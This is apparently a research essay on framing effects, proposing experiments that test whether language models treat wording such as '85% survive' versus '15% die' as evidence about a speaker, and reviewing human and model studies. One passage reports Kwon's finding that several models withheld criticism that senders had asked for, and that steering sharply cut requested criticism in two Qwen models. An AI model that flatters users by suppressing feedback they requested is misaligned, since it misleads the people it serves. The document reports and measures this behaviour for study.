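In the speaker task, 85 of every 100 patients survive with the new treatment. The standard treatment saves 75 in one version and 95 in the other. The prompt gives survivors and deaths for both treatments, in random order, so the model can't just repeat the only wording it has seen. If the model chooses frames as people do, it should give the survival rate more often when the standard treatment saves 75.

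Suppose a model acting as the speaker chooses the survival wording in 90% of runs when the new treatment is better and in 60% when it is worse. If the two cases are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the new treatment is better is 60% after the survival wording and 20% after the mortality wording. The experimenter can compare these figures with the same model's estimates as a listener.

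A model's own wording may not match its predictions of how other people write. Training on human ratings could make its tone so positive that it nearly always mentions survival, without changing those predictions. Its inferences from a user's wording should be judged against how its users choose their words, so a model that never says "15% die" could still be right to treat a user's "15% die" as a warning.

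Sher and McKenzie's dice are useful here too, because nothing obvious would bias a model toward reporting black or white. The experimenter should change the objects and colors in case the model was trained on descriptions of the original experiment.

### A model as listener

The obvious question to ask the listener is how many patients out of 100 survive with the standard treatment. But the two frames contain different numbers, 85 and 15, so anchoring could distort the estimate. If the question is about deaths instead, the estimate might be higher after "85% survive" just because 85 is a large number, which would look the same as an inference that the new treatment is better than usual. If the question is about survivors, anchoring on the 15 in "15% die" would lower the estimate when the inference should raise it.

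The simplest solution is to use a treatment that half of patients survive. "50% survive" and "50% die" contain the same number, so any difference between the estimates must come from the words. The experimenter can ask about survivors in half the conversations and deaths in the other half, and convert the answers to survival rates.

Experimenters need to ask about the writer's opinion separately, because a frame can reveal approval even without a clear reference point, as the research-team experiment shows. A model might estimate the same usual rate after both frames but still infer that the person who wrote "50% die" was advising against the treatment.

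An indirect task, in which the model isn't asked what the wording implies, is a useful check on these answers. The pouring experiment can be presented as a short story in which someone pours water from a full glass into an empty one, then puts "the half-empty glass" on a tray. The model then says which glass is on the tray. For the treatment, the experimenter could ask for a leaflet comparing the two options and record the figure the model makes up for the standard one.

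### From the estimate to the choice

A model could pass all of these tests and still not use the inference when making its choice. Researchers can investigate this by measuring the inference and the framing gap in separate conversations across many scenarios. If the inference drives the choice, the gap should be larger in scenarios where the frame shifts the model's estimate more. Such a correlation would suggest that the model uses the inference, but emotive scenarios might produce both larger shifts and larger gaps for unrelated reasons.

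Holmes and colleagues took a similar approach with people. Participants read the sentences about girls, boys and math, then took a test about two invented groups, the Balurians and the Arigans. Some questions described a journalist who believed one group was better at something and asked which of two sentences the journalist would write. Others gave a journalist's sentence and asked which group the journalist thought was better. Among 597 people, those whose judgment about math had followed the implied meaning of their sentence averaged 80% on this test, while the others averaged 70%; guessing would give 50%. The link remained after Holmes and colleagues accounted for reflective thinking and skill at reading emotions, but a 10-point difference leaves much unexplained.

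Comparing models this way is more likely to mislead than comparing people. Reasoning models may be the best at inferring what a writer thinks and also have the smallest framing gaps, because they calculate before answering. The correlation between inference skill and framing gap across models could then be negative even if inference caused the whole gap in every conversational model.

The two-group design used by Leong and colleagues provides stronger evidence and is easy to run on a model. Suppose a model chooses the new treatment in 80% of runs after reading "85% survive" and 50% after reading "15% die", a gap of 30 points. In new conversations, the model reads one of these frames and estimates the standard treatment's survival rate. The experimenter then puts each estimate into another new conversation, which states both how many patients survive and how many die under the new treatment.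 If the model now chooses the new treatment 75% of the time with estimates from the survival frame and 57% with estimates from the mortality frame, the estimates alone produce a gap of 18 points.

Experimenters should pass on the individual estimates, not their average. If half of the estimates after the mortality frame are 80 and half are 92, their average of 86 makes the standard treatment look slightly better than the new one in every conversation, even though half of the time the model estimated that it was worse.

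The other 12 points could come from bias, imitation or an inference that the estimate doesn't capture, such as one about the writer's opinion. To check the last possibility, the experimenter can pass on the model's rating of the writer's opinion along with its estimate of the usual rate. The 18 points could also be too high, as in people, because a model may give a number in its prompt more weight than an inference it never wrote down.

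### Supplying the missing fact

If a model uses the frame to infer the standard treatment's survival rate, giving it that rate should make the inference unnecessary. The idea dates back to at least 2002, when Oppenheimer, McKenzie and Le gave a conference talk called "Elimination of framing effects through explicitly provided reference points". McKenzie's list of publications and talks includes it, but the title alone doesn't show how large or reliable the result was.

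The added rate should use the same frame as the original one, since mentioning both survival and death would weaken the frame. The survival version would give survival rates of 85% for the new treatment and 80% for the standard one, and the mortality version would give death rates of 15% and 20%.

A matching placebo could give the same 80% or 20% rate for an unrelated disease. It adds the same number and emotive word but doesn't help the model judge the new treatment. If the gap between frames is 30 points with the placebo and 8 with the relevant rate, the model was probably using the frame to infer the missing comparison.

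The gap might also shrink because the standard treatment's survival rate is important in itself, and any important fact might leave less room for a bias to affect the choice. A second control could add a fact that matters just as much but is hard to infer from the frame, such as the price. The experimenter would first adjust the price until it changed the model's choices about as much as the survival rate did. If the survival rate shrinks the gap and the price doesn't, the importance of the added fact doesn't explain the drop.

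The new treatment also needs drawbacks, since a model told only about a better survival rate will choose it nearly every time under both frames. Leong and colleagues' scenario mentions unspecified advantages and disadvantages, and the experimenter could list enough side effects to keep the choice difficult. Repeating the test with a standard treatment that saves 90% would show whether the result depends on the new treatment being better.

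A framing gap that remains when the model is given both survival rates could still come from inference. The model might infer from "15% die" that the writer distrusts the treatment for some other reason. Adding the same explicit recommendation to both versions would address that. Any gap that still remained would be much harder to attribute to information in the wording, provided the model uses the added facts.

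Another version of the test, based on the study of basketball experts, uses what the model already knows. If a model knows how often professional players score, switching from "made 40% of shots" to "missed 60% of shots" should change its judgments less than a similar switch does for players in an invented sport. This version adds no sentence to the prompt, so it needs no placebo, but the experimenter should confirm that the model knows the usual scoring rate.

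### Inferences that appear only when asked for

A model asked about the doctor's opinion after choosing may invent an answer that fits its choice, and asking about it first may prompt an inference the model wouldn't otherwise have made. Questions can affect people's choices too. *On glasses half full or half empty* cites studies in which framing effects shrank when people had to give reasons for their choices. The listener questions, like comprehension checks, are therefore safest in separate conversations.

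A model's answers about what it infers from a frame show only what it can infer when asked, not what it infers while choosing. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) suggests that people draw inferences from frames quickly and largely without awareness, so they may not be able to report them either.

With open models, a researcher can look for the inference without asking the model about it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did this for a different inference, about what people want when they share something they made. Some messages began with a sign that the sender wanted recognition, such as pride in the work, and others with a request for blunt criticism. Both kinds ended with the same words, for example presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now.

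Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from these numbers which response the sender wanted. The probe was right every time in all six models, even with phrasings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that only counted words got 48%, about the same as guessing. When the sender gave only a hint, such as saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counting.

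The models didn't always act on this information. The table shows how often they withheld criticism when someone wanted recognition. The last column shows the results after Kwon *steered* the model by adding a pattern associated with that wish to its internal numbers.

| Model | Normal replies | Steered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
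| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the probe detected the wish perfectly, but at least a third of the replies didn't reflect it. A model could likewise infer that a doctor doubts a treatment and choose as if it hadn't. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the study didn't test gain and loss frames, so it shows only that a model can encode information without using it in its replies.

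The steering results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. In two of the Qwen models, the same change also reduced criticism that senders had asked for, from 77% of replies to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon also applied the probe and steering to whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or solutions. The probe detected the difference 71% to 86% of the time, but steering worked no better than adding random patterns.

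Kwon also found a case where a prompt changed the behavior it was meant to reveal. When Qwen2.5-3B was told to consider what the person was looking for, the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition fell from 65% to 45%. Adding "consider why the doctor chose these words" to a framing problem could change the framing gap just as unpredictably.

A probe for frames would be harder to design. Kwon could make the messages end identically, but "survive" and "die" are the words under study, and a probe could separate them without detecting any inference. A better approach would be to train the probe on explicit statements that something is above or below its usual level, then test it on frames that were not in its training data. The test cases should include dice and cups, so that a probe that only detects good and bad news would fail.

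### Why risky choices are harder

In the disease problem, 600 people will probably die without a program. This reference point is given and is the same for both options, so the frame doesn't need to supply a missing survival rate. If the frame carries useful information, it is probably about which program the writer prefers.

Sher and McKenzie's 2008 chapter reports preliminary evidence that the wording might carry information about the writer's preference. Participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to a committee that would make the decision. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought both preferences equally likely should therefore put the chance that the writer preferred the sure option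 at about 63% after reading "200 people will be saved" and 27% after reading "400 people will die".

But participants tended to describe the gamble the same way whichever option they preferred, as a one-third chance that 600 people would be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 would die. Sher and McKenzie warn that when both options share a frame, as in the classic problem, the information they convey together may not be the sum of what each would convey separately.

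In another of their experiments, participants had to persuade someone to choose a particular program, using the same frame to describe both options. They picked "saved" more often when promoting the sure option than when promoting the gamble. This shows that people can anticipate the framing effect, but it doesn't explain the effect. If "saved" makes listeners cautious for some other reason, such as an aversion to risking a gain, a persuader who knows this will use "saved" to promote the sure option. The wording then reveals the persuader's aim only because listeners already have the bias.

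For a language model, the speaker task should offer several complete descriptions of both programs, including all gains, all losses and a mixture, and vary which program the model is supposed to prefer. The listener task should show one version of the problem and ask which program the writer favors, with "neither" as an option. If the model gives the same answers after both frames, an inference about the writer's preference can't explain its framing gap. If the answers differ, the experimenter can state the writer's preference in both versions and see whether the gap closes. These tests need a new scenario, because a model that recognizes the disease problem might name the option most people chose in 1981 instead of inferring anything about the writer.

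## Saying that the wording was chosen at random

In a typical framing experiment, a computer randomly assigns participants to read "85% survive" or "15% die", so the choice of wording gives no information about the treatment. But participants usually don't know that. They see one description, assume someone chose it for a reason, and may draw the conclusion that would be sensible outside the laboratory.

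The experimenter can tell readers that a coin toss picked the wording. If they believe this, the wording is no longer evidence about the treatment or about anyone's opinion of it, and the two frames are information equivalent. An inference about the speaker should then stop affecting the answer, but a bias should still affect it, because "die" is just as unpleasant a word when it is chosen at random.

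### Three versions of one prompt

The treatment scenario is a good place to start because it uses attribute frames, for which the evidence for leakage is strongest. Each prompt describes the new treatment and its drawbacks, gives its result in one frame, and adds one of these sentences. The model then chooses between the new treatment and the standard one.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Coin | We could have worded this result in more than one way, and a coin toss decided which wording you see. |
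| Placebo | We could have printed this page in more than one font, and a coin toss decided which font you see. |
| Expert | We could have worded this result in more than one way, and an expert doctor decided which wording you see. |

All three sentences have 20 words. The placebo does not specify who chose the wording. The expert version draws as much attention to the wording as the coin version but describes the choice as deliberate.

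If the framing gap is 30 points with the placebo, 10 with the coin and 32 with the expert, the model was probably treating the wording as somebody's choice all along, since mentioning the expert adds almost nothing to the gap and mentioning the coin removes most of it. If the gap is instead 10 points with the coin and 12 with the expert, any mention of alternative wordings shrinks it, whether or not the choice was random, perhaps because the mention prompts the model to work out the other figure.

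The coin sentence doesn't specify the other wording. "We could have given the survival rate or the death rate" would be clearer, but it would weaken the frame by putting both outcomes into every prompt. Without that detail, a model might interpret the coin flip as a choice between "85% survive" and "85% are still alive", in which case the decision to talk about survival would still look deliberate. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the other wording might have been would reveal this misunderstanding.

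The position of the sentence about the coin toss may also matter. Most language models process text from left to right, so the coin toss can affect how a model initially processes "die" only if it is mentioned first. If it is mentioned later, the model can only discount what it has already read. Testing both orders would show whether this makes a difference.

A finer version of the test varies how often the wording is chosen at random. The prompt could say that a computer picks the wording at random for half of the leaflets and the doctor picks it for the rest. With the doctor's habits from the earlier example, a patient's belief would then differ by 0.20 between the two wordings, compared with 0.42 when the doctor always chooses and 0.04 when the computer chooses nine times in ten. If the framing gap shrank in steps like these, it would be hard to explain the change as a side effect of the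 word "random", because that word appears in every version with a computer.

### People who learn that chance was involved

Psychologists were telling people that their information had been selected at random before the debate about leakage began. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues revisited a well-known finding that people judge someone's profession from a personality sketch and neglect how common the profession is. People relied less on the sketch when they were told that a computer had assembled it from randomly drawn statements than when they thought a psychologist had written it. Jon Krosnick, Fan Li and Darrin Lehman had reported a similar result in 1990 for the order of information. People gave more weight to figures about a whole group when those figures came last, apparently because speakers tend to save the important part for the end. Telling people that the order was random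 reduced this effect.

In both cases people had much the same material, but they lost a reason to think that somebody had chosen or arranged it to make a point. The coin sentence is meant to remove the same reason for thinking that somebody chose a frame to make a point.

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, applied this reasoning to framing itself in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. They reasoned that a listener might take "a 90% chance of winning" as a hint to accept a gamble and "a 10% chance of losing" as a hint to be careful. They weakened the hint in two ways. The Choice Limitation manipulation made the speaker seem less free to choose the frame, and the Interest Alignment manipulation varied whether the speaker and listener were cooperating or competing. They expected a smaller framing effect whenever the wording conveyed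 nothing useful or trustworthy.

Limiting the speaker's choice reduced the framing effect only sometimes, mainly in within-subject designs, where the same person answers under more than one condition. Competition reduced it consistently in both within-subject and between-subject designs. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that people can adapt to how informative a frame is, but that competition makes them think about the speaker more readily than limiting the speaker's choice does.

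Low precision may explain part of the weaker result. The experiments averaged about 200 people each. If that many people were split into four equal groups and each made one choice, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 28 points. But competition had an effect in between-subject designs too, so the effect of limiting the speaker's choice is probably smaller, not just harder to detect.

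People may also need a comparison before they notice how free a speaker was to choose the words. Someone who has just dealt with a speaker who could choose them notices at once when the next speaker can't, but may never think about it if they meet only the second speaker. With an opponent, most people are on their guard without any prompting. Competition could also make listeners doubt the stated odds, which might make both frames less persuasive for reasons unrelated to the choice of words.

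Experimenters normally give a language model each prompt in a new conversation, which makes the design between-subject. Limiting a speaker's choice had the least effect on people in that kind of design. A model could therefore interpret frames exactly as people do and still show little change when it learns about the coin, so a null result is weaker evidence against pragmatic inference than it seems.

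An experimenter could put two leaflets about different diseases in one prompt and tell the model that a doctor chose the wording of one, while the wording of the other was chosen by coin toss. Both leaflets would use survival rates in half of the conversations and death rates in the other half, and the model would rate both treatments. If it treats wording as evidence, the frame should affect its rating of the treatment in the doctor's leaflet more than its rating of the other. The design's weakness is that the contrast also hints at what the experimenter is looking for.

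### Random numbers and reliable sources

None of the framing studies of language models described so far told the model anything about how the wording was chosen. A direct test with frames may exist, but the closest well-documented test concerns anchoring.

Jhang's experiment studies anchoring, which differs from framing because an anchor adds a number to the prompt, whereas two frames express the same fact in different words. But the experiment varies whether a piece of text comes from chance or from an informative source, which is exactly what the coin sentence is meant to vary.

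Jhang used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. As outlined earlier, the prompts attributed a number 1.5 times too high or too low either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The random version also asked whether the truth was higher or lower. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far the numbers moved, on a logarithmic scale:

index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

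If the true answer is 1,000, the numbers are 1,500 and 667. A model that answers 1,200 after the high number and 900 after the low one has an index of ln(1.33)/ln(2.25), or 0.35. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the numbers.

The table gives the average index when models replied with a single estimate. Jhang tested Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings.

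| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

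GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved their answers almost halfway toward a number when it came from a reliable source, and hardly at all when the same number came from a random generator. Both models can clearly take account of where text came from. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to show whether those models can do the same.

The low figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash don't necessarily mean that it failed to take the source into account. In a pilot, it could already answer 80% to 85% of the questions, so it had little need for either number. The form of the reply also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the estimates at the high setting were influenced more by the reliable source than by the random number, a difference of 0.17. Jhang treated all of these comparisons between sources as descriptive and did not include them in the preregistered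 tests.

Every number in the experiment came with an explanation of its origin, so we can't tell whether mentioning the random generator weakened the number's influence or mentioning the reliable source strengthened it. A framing experiment also needs a version in which the prompt gives no origin.

A random frame is also harder to ignore than a random number. A model loses no useful information by ignoring a number from a random generator, but "15% die" is still true and is the only statement of the result, so the model has to keep the fact and discard only what the choice of words suggested. A model that ignores random anchors may therefore still be influenced by random frames.

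### Defaults that nobody recommended

Jhang's experiment on defaults is closer to framing in one respect, because a default, like a frame, can contain a hidden recommendation. An option already ticked on a form may be the current arrangement, it may be the easiest to accept, and somebody may have ticked it because it suits most people. Earlier experiments on language models often mixed these three things together, and their results conflict. Jhang cites Malberg and colleagues, who found that models preferred change on average, and Horton and colleagues, who found that models preferred the status quo.

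Jhang separated pragmatic inference from bias using 32 everyday decisions, each with two options. The model estimated the probability that one option was better for the person in the story. In one version, a label marked an option as the status quo, and in another, a form had an option already filled in. In both, Jhang told the model that the label or default was random and that switching cost nothing. In a third version, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option.

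Moving the random label or the random default from one option to the other changed the average estimate by less than 2 points for every model. Moving the adviser's recommendation changed it by 50 to 72 points. The results for the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, were much less precise than the others, so effects of several points in either direction remain possible for those two.

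The pragmatic account would predict this result, but we would also see it if these models didn't favor defaults in the first place. Jhang did not include a version that presented a default without explaining how it was chosen. If such a default had moved the estimates by 15 points, we could say that telling the models it was chosen at random removed an implied endorsement. Without that version, we can't tell whether the default had any effect to remove. The models were also judging what was best for someone else, not choosing for themselves.

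### Frames in an arithmetic problem

Jhang did vary frames in another part of the study, although the prompts didn't say who had chosen them. The problems described a population that was 60% Group A and 40% Group B, gave either the success rate or the failure rate of each group, and asked for the overall chance of success. The right answer was the same in both versions. For example, if 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B succeed, the overall success rate is 46%, whether the prompt gives those rates or the failure rates of 50% and 60%.

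The models answered on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, and their answers were then converted to percentages. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b gave the same answers under both frames. The answers of four models that replied without reasoning differed between the frames by 7 to 22 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is ordinary inconsistency, since the measure counts differences in either direction.

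Information leakage can't justify these differences, because nothing about the speaker changes the arithmetic, so this kind of problem is a useful control for the coin sentence. Telling the model that a coin chose between success and failure rates gives it no reason to change its answer. If the difference between the frames shrinks anyway, the sentence is making the model more careful in general, and a similar reduction in the treatment scenario would be weak evidence of leakage.

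### Instructions to ignore information

The coin sentence gives the model a fact without telling it what to do with that fact. Only a model that was using the wording as evidence has a reason to change its answer. An instruction to ignore the wording couldn't separate the explanations, because a model that managed to follow it would show a smaller gap under the bias account too.

Telling a model to ignore something can still show whether it can undo the effect of text it has already read. Jhang tested this with hindsight. Models estimated how likely an outcome was in 90 short everyday situations. In other conversations, Jhang told them that the outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone, sometimes explicitly instructing them to set the outcome aside. The table shows how far each model's average estimate in these conversations was from its estimate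 when it hadn't been told the outcome.

| Model | Outcome known, no instruction | Outcome known, told to set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46 points | −2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +1 | −3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +9 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −3 | −4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46 | −8 |

The instruction worked remarkably well for the models that needed it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it removed an effect of 46 points. Yet the models didn't quite return to the answers they gave without the information. In four of the six rows, the estimate with the instruction was reliably below the original one, as if the model had corrected too far. (Jhang mentions other possible causes, including the wording of the question and models' prior exposure to these situations, which come from a public dataset.)

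A model that overcorrects for a frame could reverse the gap. Suppose it chooses the new treatment 70% of the time after "85% survive" and 50% after "15% die", and these shares change to 58% and 62% when the prompt adds that a coin toss decided the wording. The gap has gone from 20 points to −4. A coin toss wouldn't reverse a bias, and a perfect listener's gap would fall to zero. The most likely explanation is that the model compensates for a frame that might be misleading, but by too much.

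Some instructions work less well. When Zhang and colleagues told their models to rely on the probabilities and not the wording, more than a fifth of recommendations still changed with the frame.

The surest way to stop a model from using information is to keep it out of the prompt. Jhang cites research by Christian and Mazor that distinguishes withholding information from an instruction to ignore it. For frames, one conversation could turn "15% die" into a full statement of survivors and deaths in a fixed format, and the model could then make the choice in a new conversation that contains only that statement. If the gap is 12 points with the coin sentence and zero after this rewriting, the 12 points come from seeing the original wording. But rewriting removes bias as well as leakage, so it can serve as a baseline for the coin test but can't replace it.

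### When the gap survives

If a gap remains after the coin sentence is added, the simplest explanation is that the model didn't use the sentence. If the gap is larger with the expert than with the coin, the model is taking some account of who chose the words, though perhaps not enough. If the gap is the same in all three versions, a comprehension check can show whether the model registered the sentence.

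A model may also treat the sentence as possibly false, which would justify keeping part of the gap. Prompts often contain invented claims, and real doctors don't choose at random how to describe a treatment. A more believable story might help, such as a hospital that is comparing two leaflets and sends each patient one at random. In a separate conversation, the experimenter can ask the model how likely it is that the wording was really chosen at random.

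The most awkward possibility is that the inference has become a habit. McKenzie and colleagues discuss an illusion by the psychologist Roger Shepard in which two tabletops have the same shape on the page, but one looks longer and narrower. The visual system treats the drawing as a real scene, where the same cues would be a good guide to depth. The illusion persists even when viewers know the drawing is flat. A model trained on many sentences in which "15% die" accompanied bad news might likewise still treat the phrase as a sign of bad news after being told about the coin.

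Such a habit lies between the pragmatic account and the bias account. It begins as a reasonable inference from how people talk but no longer responds to evidence about the speaker. The listener task from the previous section, in which the experimenter asks the model to estimate the standard treatment's survival rate, can help identify the habit when the prompt includes the coin sentence.

| With the coin sentence in the prompt | Likely explanation |
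|---|---|
| The estimate and the choice both still depend on the frame | The model still draws the inference, out of habit or because it ignores or doubts the sentence. |
| The estimate no longer depends on the frame, but the choice does | Something else drives the choice, such as bias, imitation or the lack of a settled preference. |
| Neither depends on the frame | The model was probably using the frame as evidence, if both effects were present with the placebo. |

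The second row is less conclusive than it looks, because the estimate and the choice come from separate conversations and the model may use the coin sentence in only one of them.

Such a habit may do little harm outside the laboratory. McKenzie and colleagues mention a man who lost his sight at age three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. He isn't fooled by Shepard's illusion, because he has trouble interpreting what he sees. Similarly, a model with no framing gap might be bad at understanding what doctors and patients mean. The coin test measures whether a model can stop making an inference when it no longer applies, which is a different skill from making the inference when it does.

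### Models that already assume random wording

The argument so far depends on a model taking the wording as deliberate unless it learns otherwise, which is doubtful if the model recognizes the problem. The disease problem appears in many textbooks, usually next to an explanation that half of the participants read the other version, so a model that recognizes it has in effect already read the coin sentence.

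Adding the sentence would then change very little. If the gap is 5 points with the placebo and 4 with the coin, an experimenter might conclude that the model never treats wording as evidence, when it had only stopped doing so for this problem. A recognized problem can also produce a small gap because the same textbooks teach that the two answers should match.

The expert version can detect inferences from wording that the coin version misses. If the gap rises from 5 points with the placebo to 22 with the expert, the model uses wording as evidence once the prompt gives a reason to think that somebody chose it. The expert version is also more promising for reasoning models, which Chandramouli and Gernand left out because frames hardly affect them. Those models' gaps can grow even though they have little room to shrink. If naming a knowledgeable speaker opens a gap in a model that had none,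 the model's earlier consistency did not come from an inability to infer things from wording.

New scenarios reduce the chance of recognition but don't remove it, because any tidy choice between two options with round numbers looks like an experiment. The experimenter could place the frame inside an ordinary task, such as a long email from a clinic that the model has to answer on a patient's behalf, and then ask in separate conversations what the text is probably for. If the answer is "a psychology experiment" in 80% of conversations about the short version and 10% of those about the email, and the placebo gap is larger in the email, recognition may have been hiding part of the effect. The two texts differ in many other ways, so a more informative test is whether the coin sentence removes more of the gap in the email than in the short version.

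## Changing the speaker's interests

An experimenter can also leave the choice of words to the speaker, rather than to a coin toss, and change what the speaker gains from it. If a doctor with no stake in the decision writes that 85% of patients survive a new treatment, a patient has some reason to think that it compares well with others. The same sentence is weaker evidence of this when it comes from a representative who earns a commission on each sale. It is no evidence when it comes from a hospital database that prints every result as a survival rate, because the database would use the same format for a bad treatment.

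If a model draws inferences from frames, its responses should change with these differences. A simple bias gives no reason to expect a change, since the words are identical in all three cases.

### A speaker who wants to persuade

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) extends the Rational Speech Act models described earlier to speakers who want the listener's belief to be true but also to serve the speaker's own interests. These speakers still imagine a literal listener, for whom the two frames mean the same thing, so the model needs a small change before it can make predictions about framing.

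Suppose the speaker imagines a trusting patient instead, who assumes that everyone talks like the doctor in the earlier example. She puts the chance that the new treatment is better than the standard one at 0.67 after "85% survive" and at 0.25 after "15% die". The speaker knows which treatment is better and picks each wording with a probability proportional to

P(truth | wording)^a × P(goal | wording)^b

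Here P is the trusting patient's belief, "truth" is what is actually the case, and "goal" is what the speaker wants her to believe. The exponent a measures how much the speaker cares about the truth, and b how much the speaker wants to persuade.

For an adviser who cares only about the truth, a is 1 and b is 0. If the new treatment is better, "survive" gets a weight of 0.67 and the other wording gets 0.25, so the adviser says "survive" 73% of the time. If it is worse, the weights are 0.33 and 0.75, and the adviser says "survive" 31% of the time. A shrewder patient, who knows a and b and starts out thinking both cases equally likely, can then use Bayes' rule to work out from the wording how likely the new treatment is to be better. The sellers in the table want her to believe that it is.

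| Speaker | a | b | Says "survive" if better / if worse | Chance of "better" after "survive" | Chance of "better" after "die" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 1 | 0 | 73% / 31% | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Seller who also cares about the truth | 1 | 2 | 95% / 76% | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Seller who cares less about it | 0.5 | 2 | 92% / 83% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Seller who doesn't care about it | 0 | 2 | 88% / 88% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
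| Opponent who wants the patient to be wrong | −1 | 0 | 27% / 69% | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The first seller's wish to sell makes "survive" much weaker evidence, but it makes "die" the kind of rare admission described earlier. The difference between the two frames therefore falls only from 0.42 to 0.38, and even an overwhelming wish to sell would not bring it below 0.36.

In this model, the odds that the treatment is better are 6^a times as high after "survive" as after "die", whatever the value of b. The inference weakens as the speaker cares less about the truth (a lower a), disappears when a is zero, and reverses when a is negative. A prompt that only mentions a commission raises b but doesn't specify a, so a language model that reasons correctly might show almost the same framing gap for the seller as for the doctor.

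### Why an opponent need not reverse the inference

The opponent in the last row expects the patient to trust the frames. An opponent who realizes that she reads them backward can mislead her by talking like an honest adviser again, and then she should go back to trusting the frames. Each player can therefore exploit any fixed habit in the other. As Leong explains, when one player's gain is the other's loss, the speaker does best by choosing frames at random and the listener does best by ignoring them.

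A listener can also learn from a predictable liar. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyzes listeners who know what a speaker would declare in each situation and can therefore infer which situations could have produced a lie. In the table, the opponent's "die" and the adviser's "survive" both raise the patient's belief to 0.70. An opponent who realizes this may prefer to reveal nothing. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, by Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, treats being uninformative as a separate option from lying and misleading.

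Few speakers in ordinary life are opponents in this sense. A seller, for example, benefits from the patient being wrong only if it leads to a sale.

People reverse an inference if they think the speaker would have shown stronger evidence had there been any. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which a judge had to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, was above 5 inches. A contestant who could see the sticks showed the judge one of them. The contestant won if the judge said "longer" or, for other judges, "shorter". A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but if the contestant wanted that answer, it also suggests that they had nothing longer to show.

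Of the 723 participants, 485 had said beforehand that a contestant would show the strongest stick available. After weak evidence, their average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence moved them away from the contestant's side. The other 238 participants expected contestants to hold something back, and their average was 50.1. Everyone knew what the contestant wanted, so the direction of the inference depended on participants' expectations about the contestant's strategy as well as on the motive.

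An experimenter can also ask a language model, in separate conversations, which wording a given speaker would use if the treatment were better and which if it were worse. From the two answers, the experimenter can predict whether that speaker's frame should have the usual effect, no effect, or the opposite effect.

### Messengers and guessers

The closest human test with frames is a game about cups of water. In *Friend or Foe?*, a 2018 poster, Leong and McKenzie split 146 students into 73 pairs, each with a messenger and a guesser. Leong's dissertation gives the full results. On each trial, the messenger saw how full two cups were, a target cup and a hidden one, and described the target to the guesser by how full or how empty it was. From that description alone, the guesser had to say whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. Both players then saw whether the guess was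 right.

The first 16 trials were cooperative, and both players earned a point for a correct guess. The next 16 were competitive, so the guesser earned a point for a correct guess, but the messenger earned one when the guesser was wrong.

| | Cooperative block | Competitive block |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger says "full" when the hidden cup is emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Messenger says "full" when the hidden cup is fuller | 27% | 60% |
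| Guesser answers "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Guesser answers "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Guesses that were correct | 78% | 54% |

Messengers stopped choosing frames according to the facts, and guessers stopped responding to frames. The difference between the guessers' answers after "full" and after "empty" fell from 43 points to 1. This matches the theory of such games, under which guessers should ignore the frame rather than take it to mean the opposite.

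All players did the blocks in the same order, which weakens the conclusion. By the competitive block, they had done 16 trials and may have been bored or tired. They also got feedback after every trial, so guessers could have learned that the frames had become useless without thinking about the messenger's motives. The order is less worrying because Ghasemi and colleagues found that competition reduces framing effects even when different people see each condition.

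Part of the cooperative result may also come from guessers matching their answer to the speaker's word. They completed the sentence "The target cup is ___ than the hidden cup", and could easily answer "fuller" after reading "full". In a follow-up with 49 cooperative pairs, Leong asked about the hidden cup instead. Pairs were then as likely to settle on the opposite code, in which "full" meant the target cup was emptier, as on the usual one (40% of trials each). An adaptation of the game for a language model should therefore ask the question both ways.

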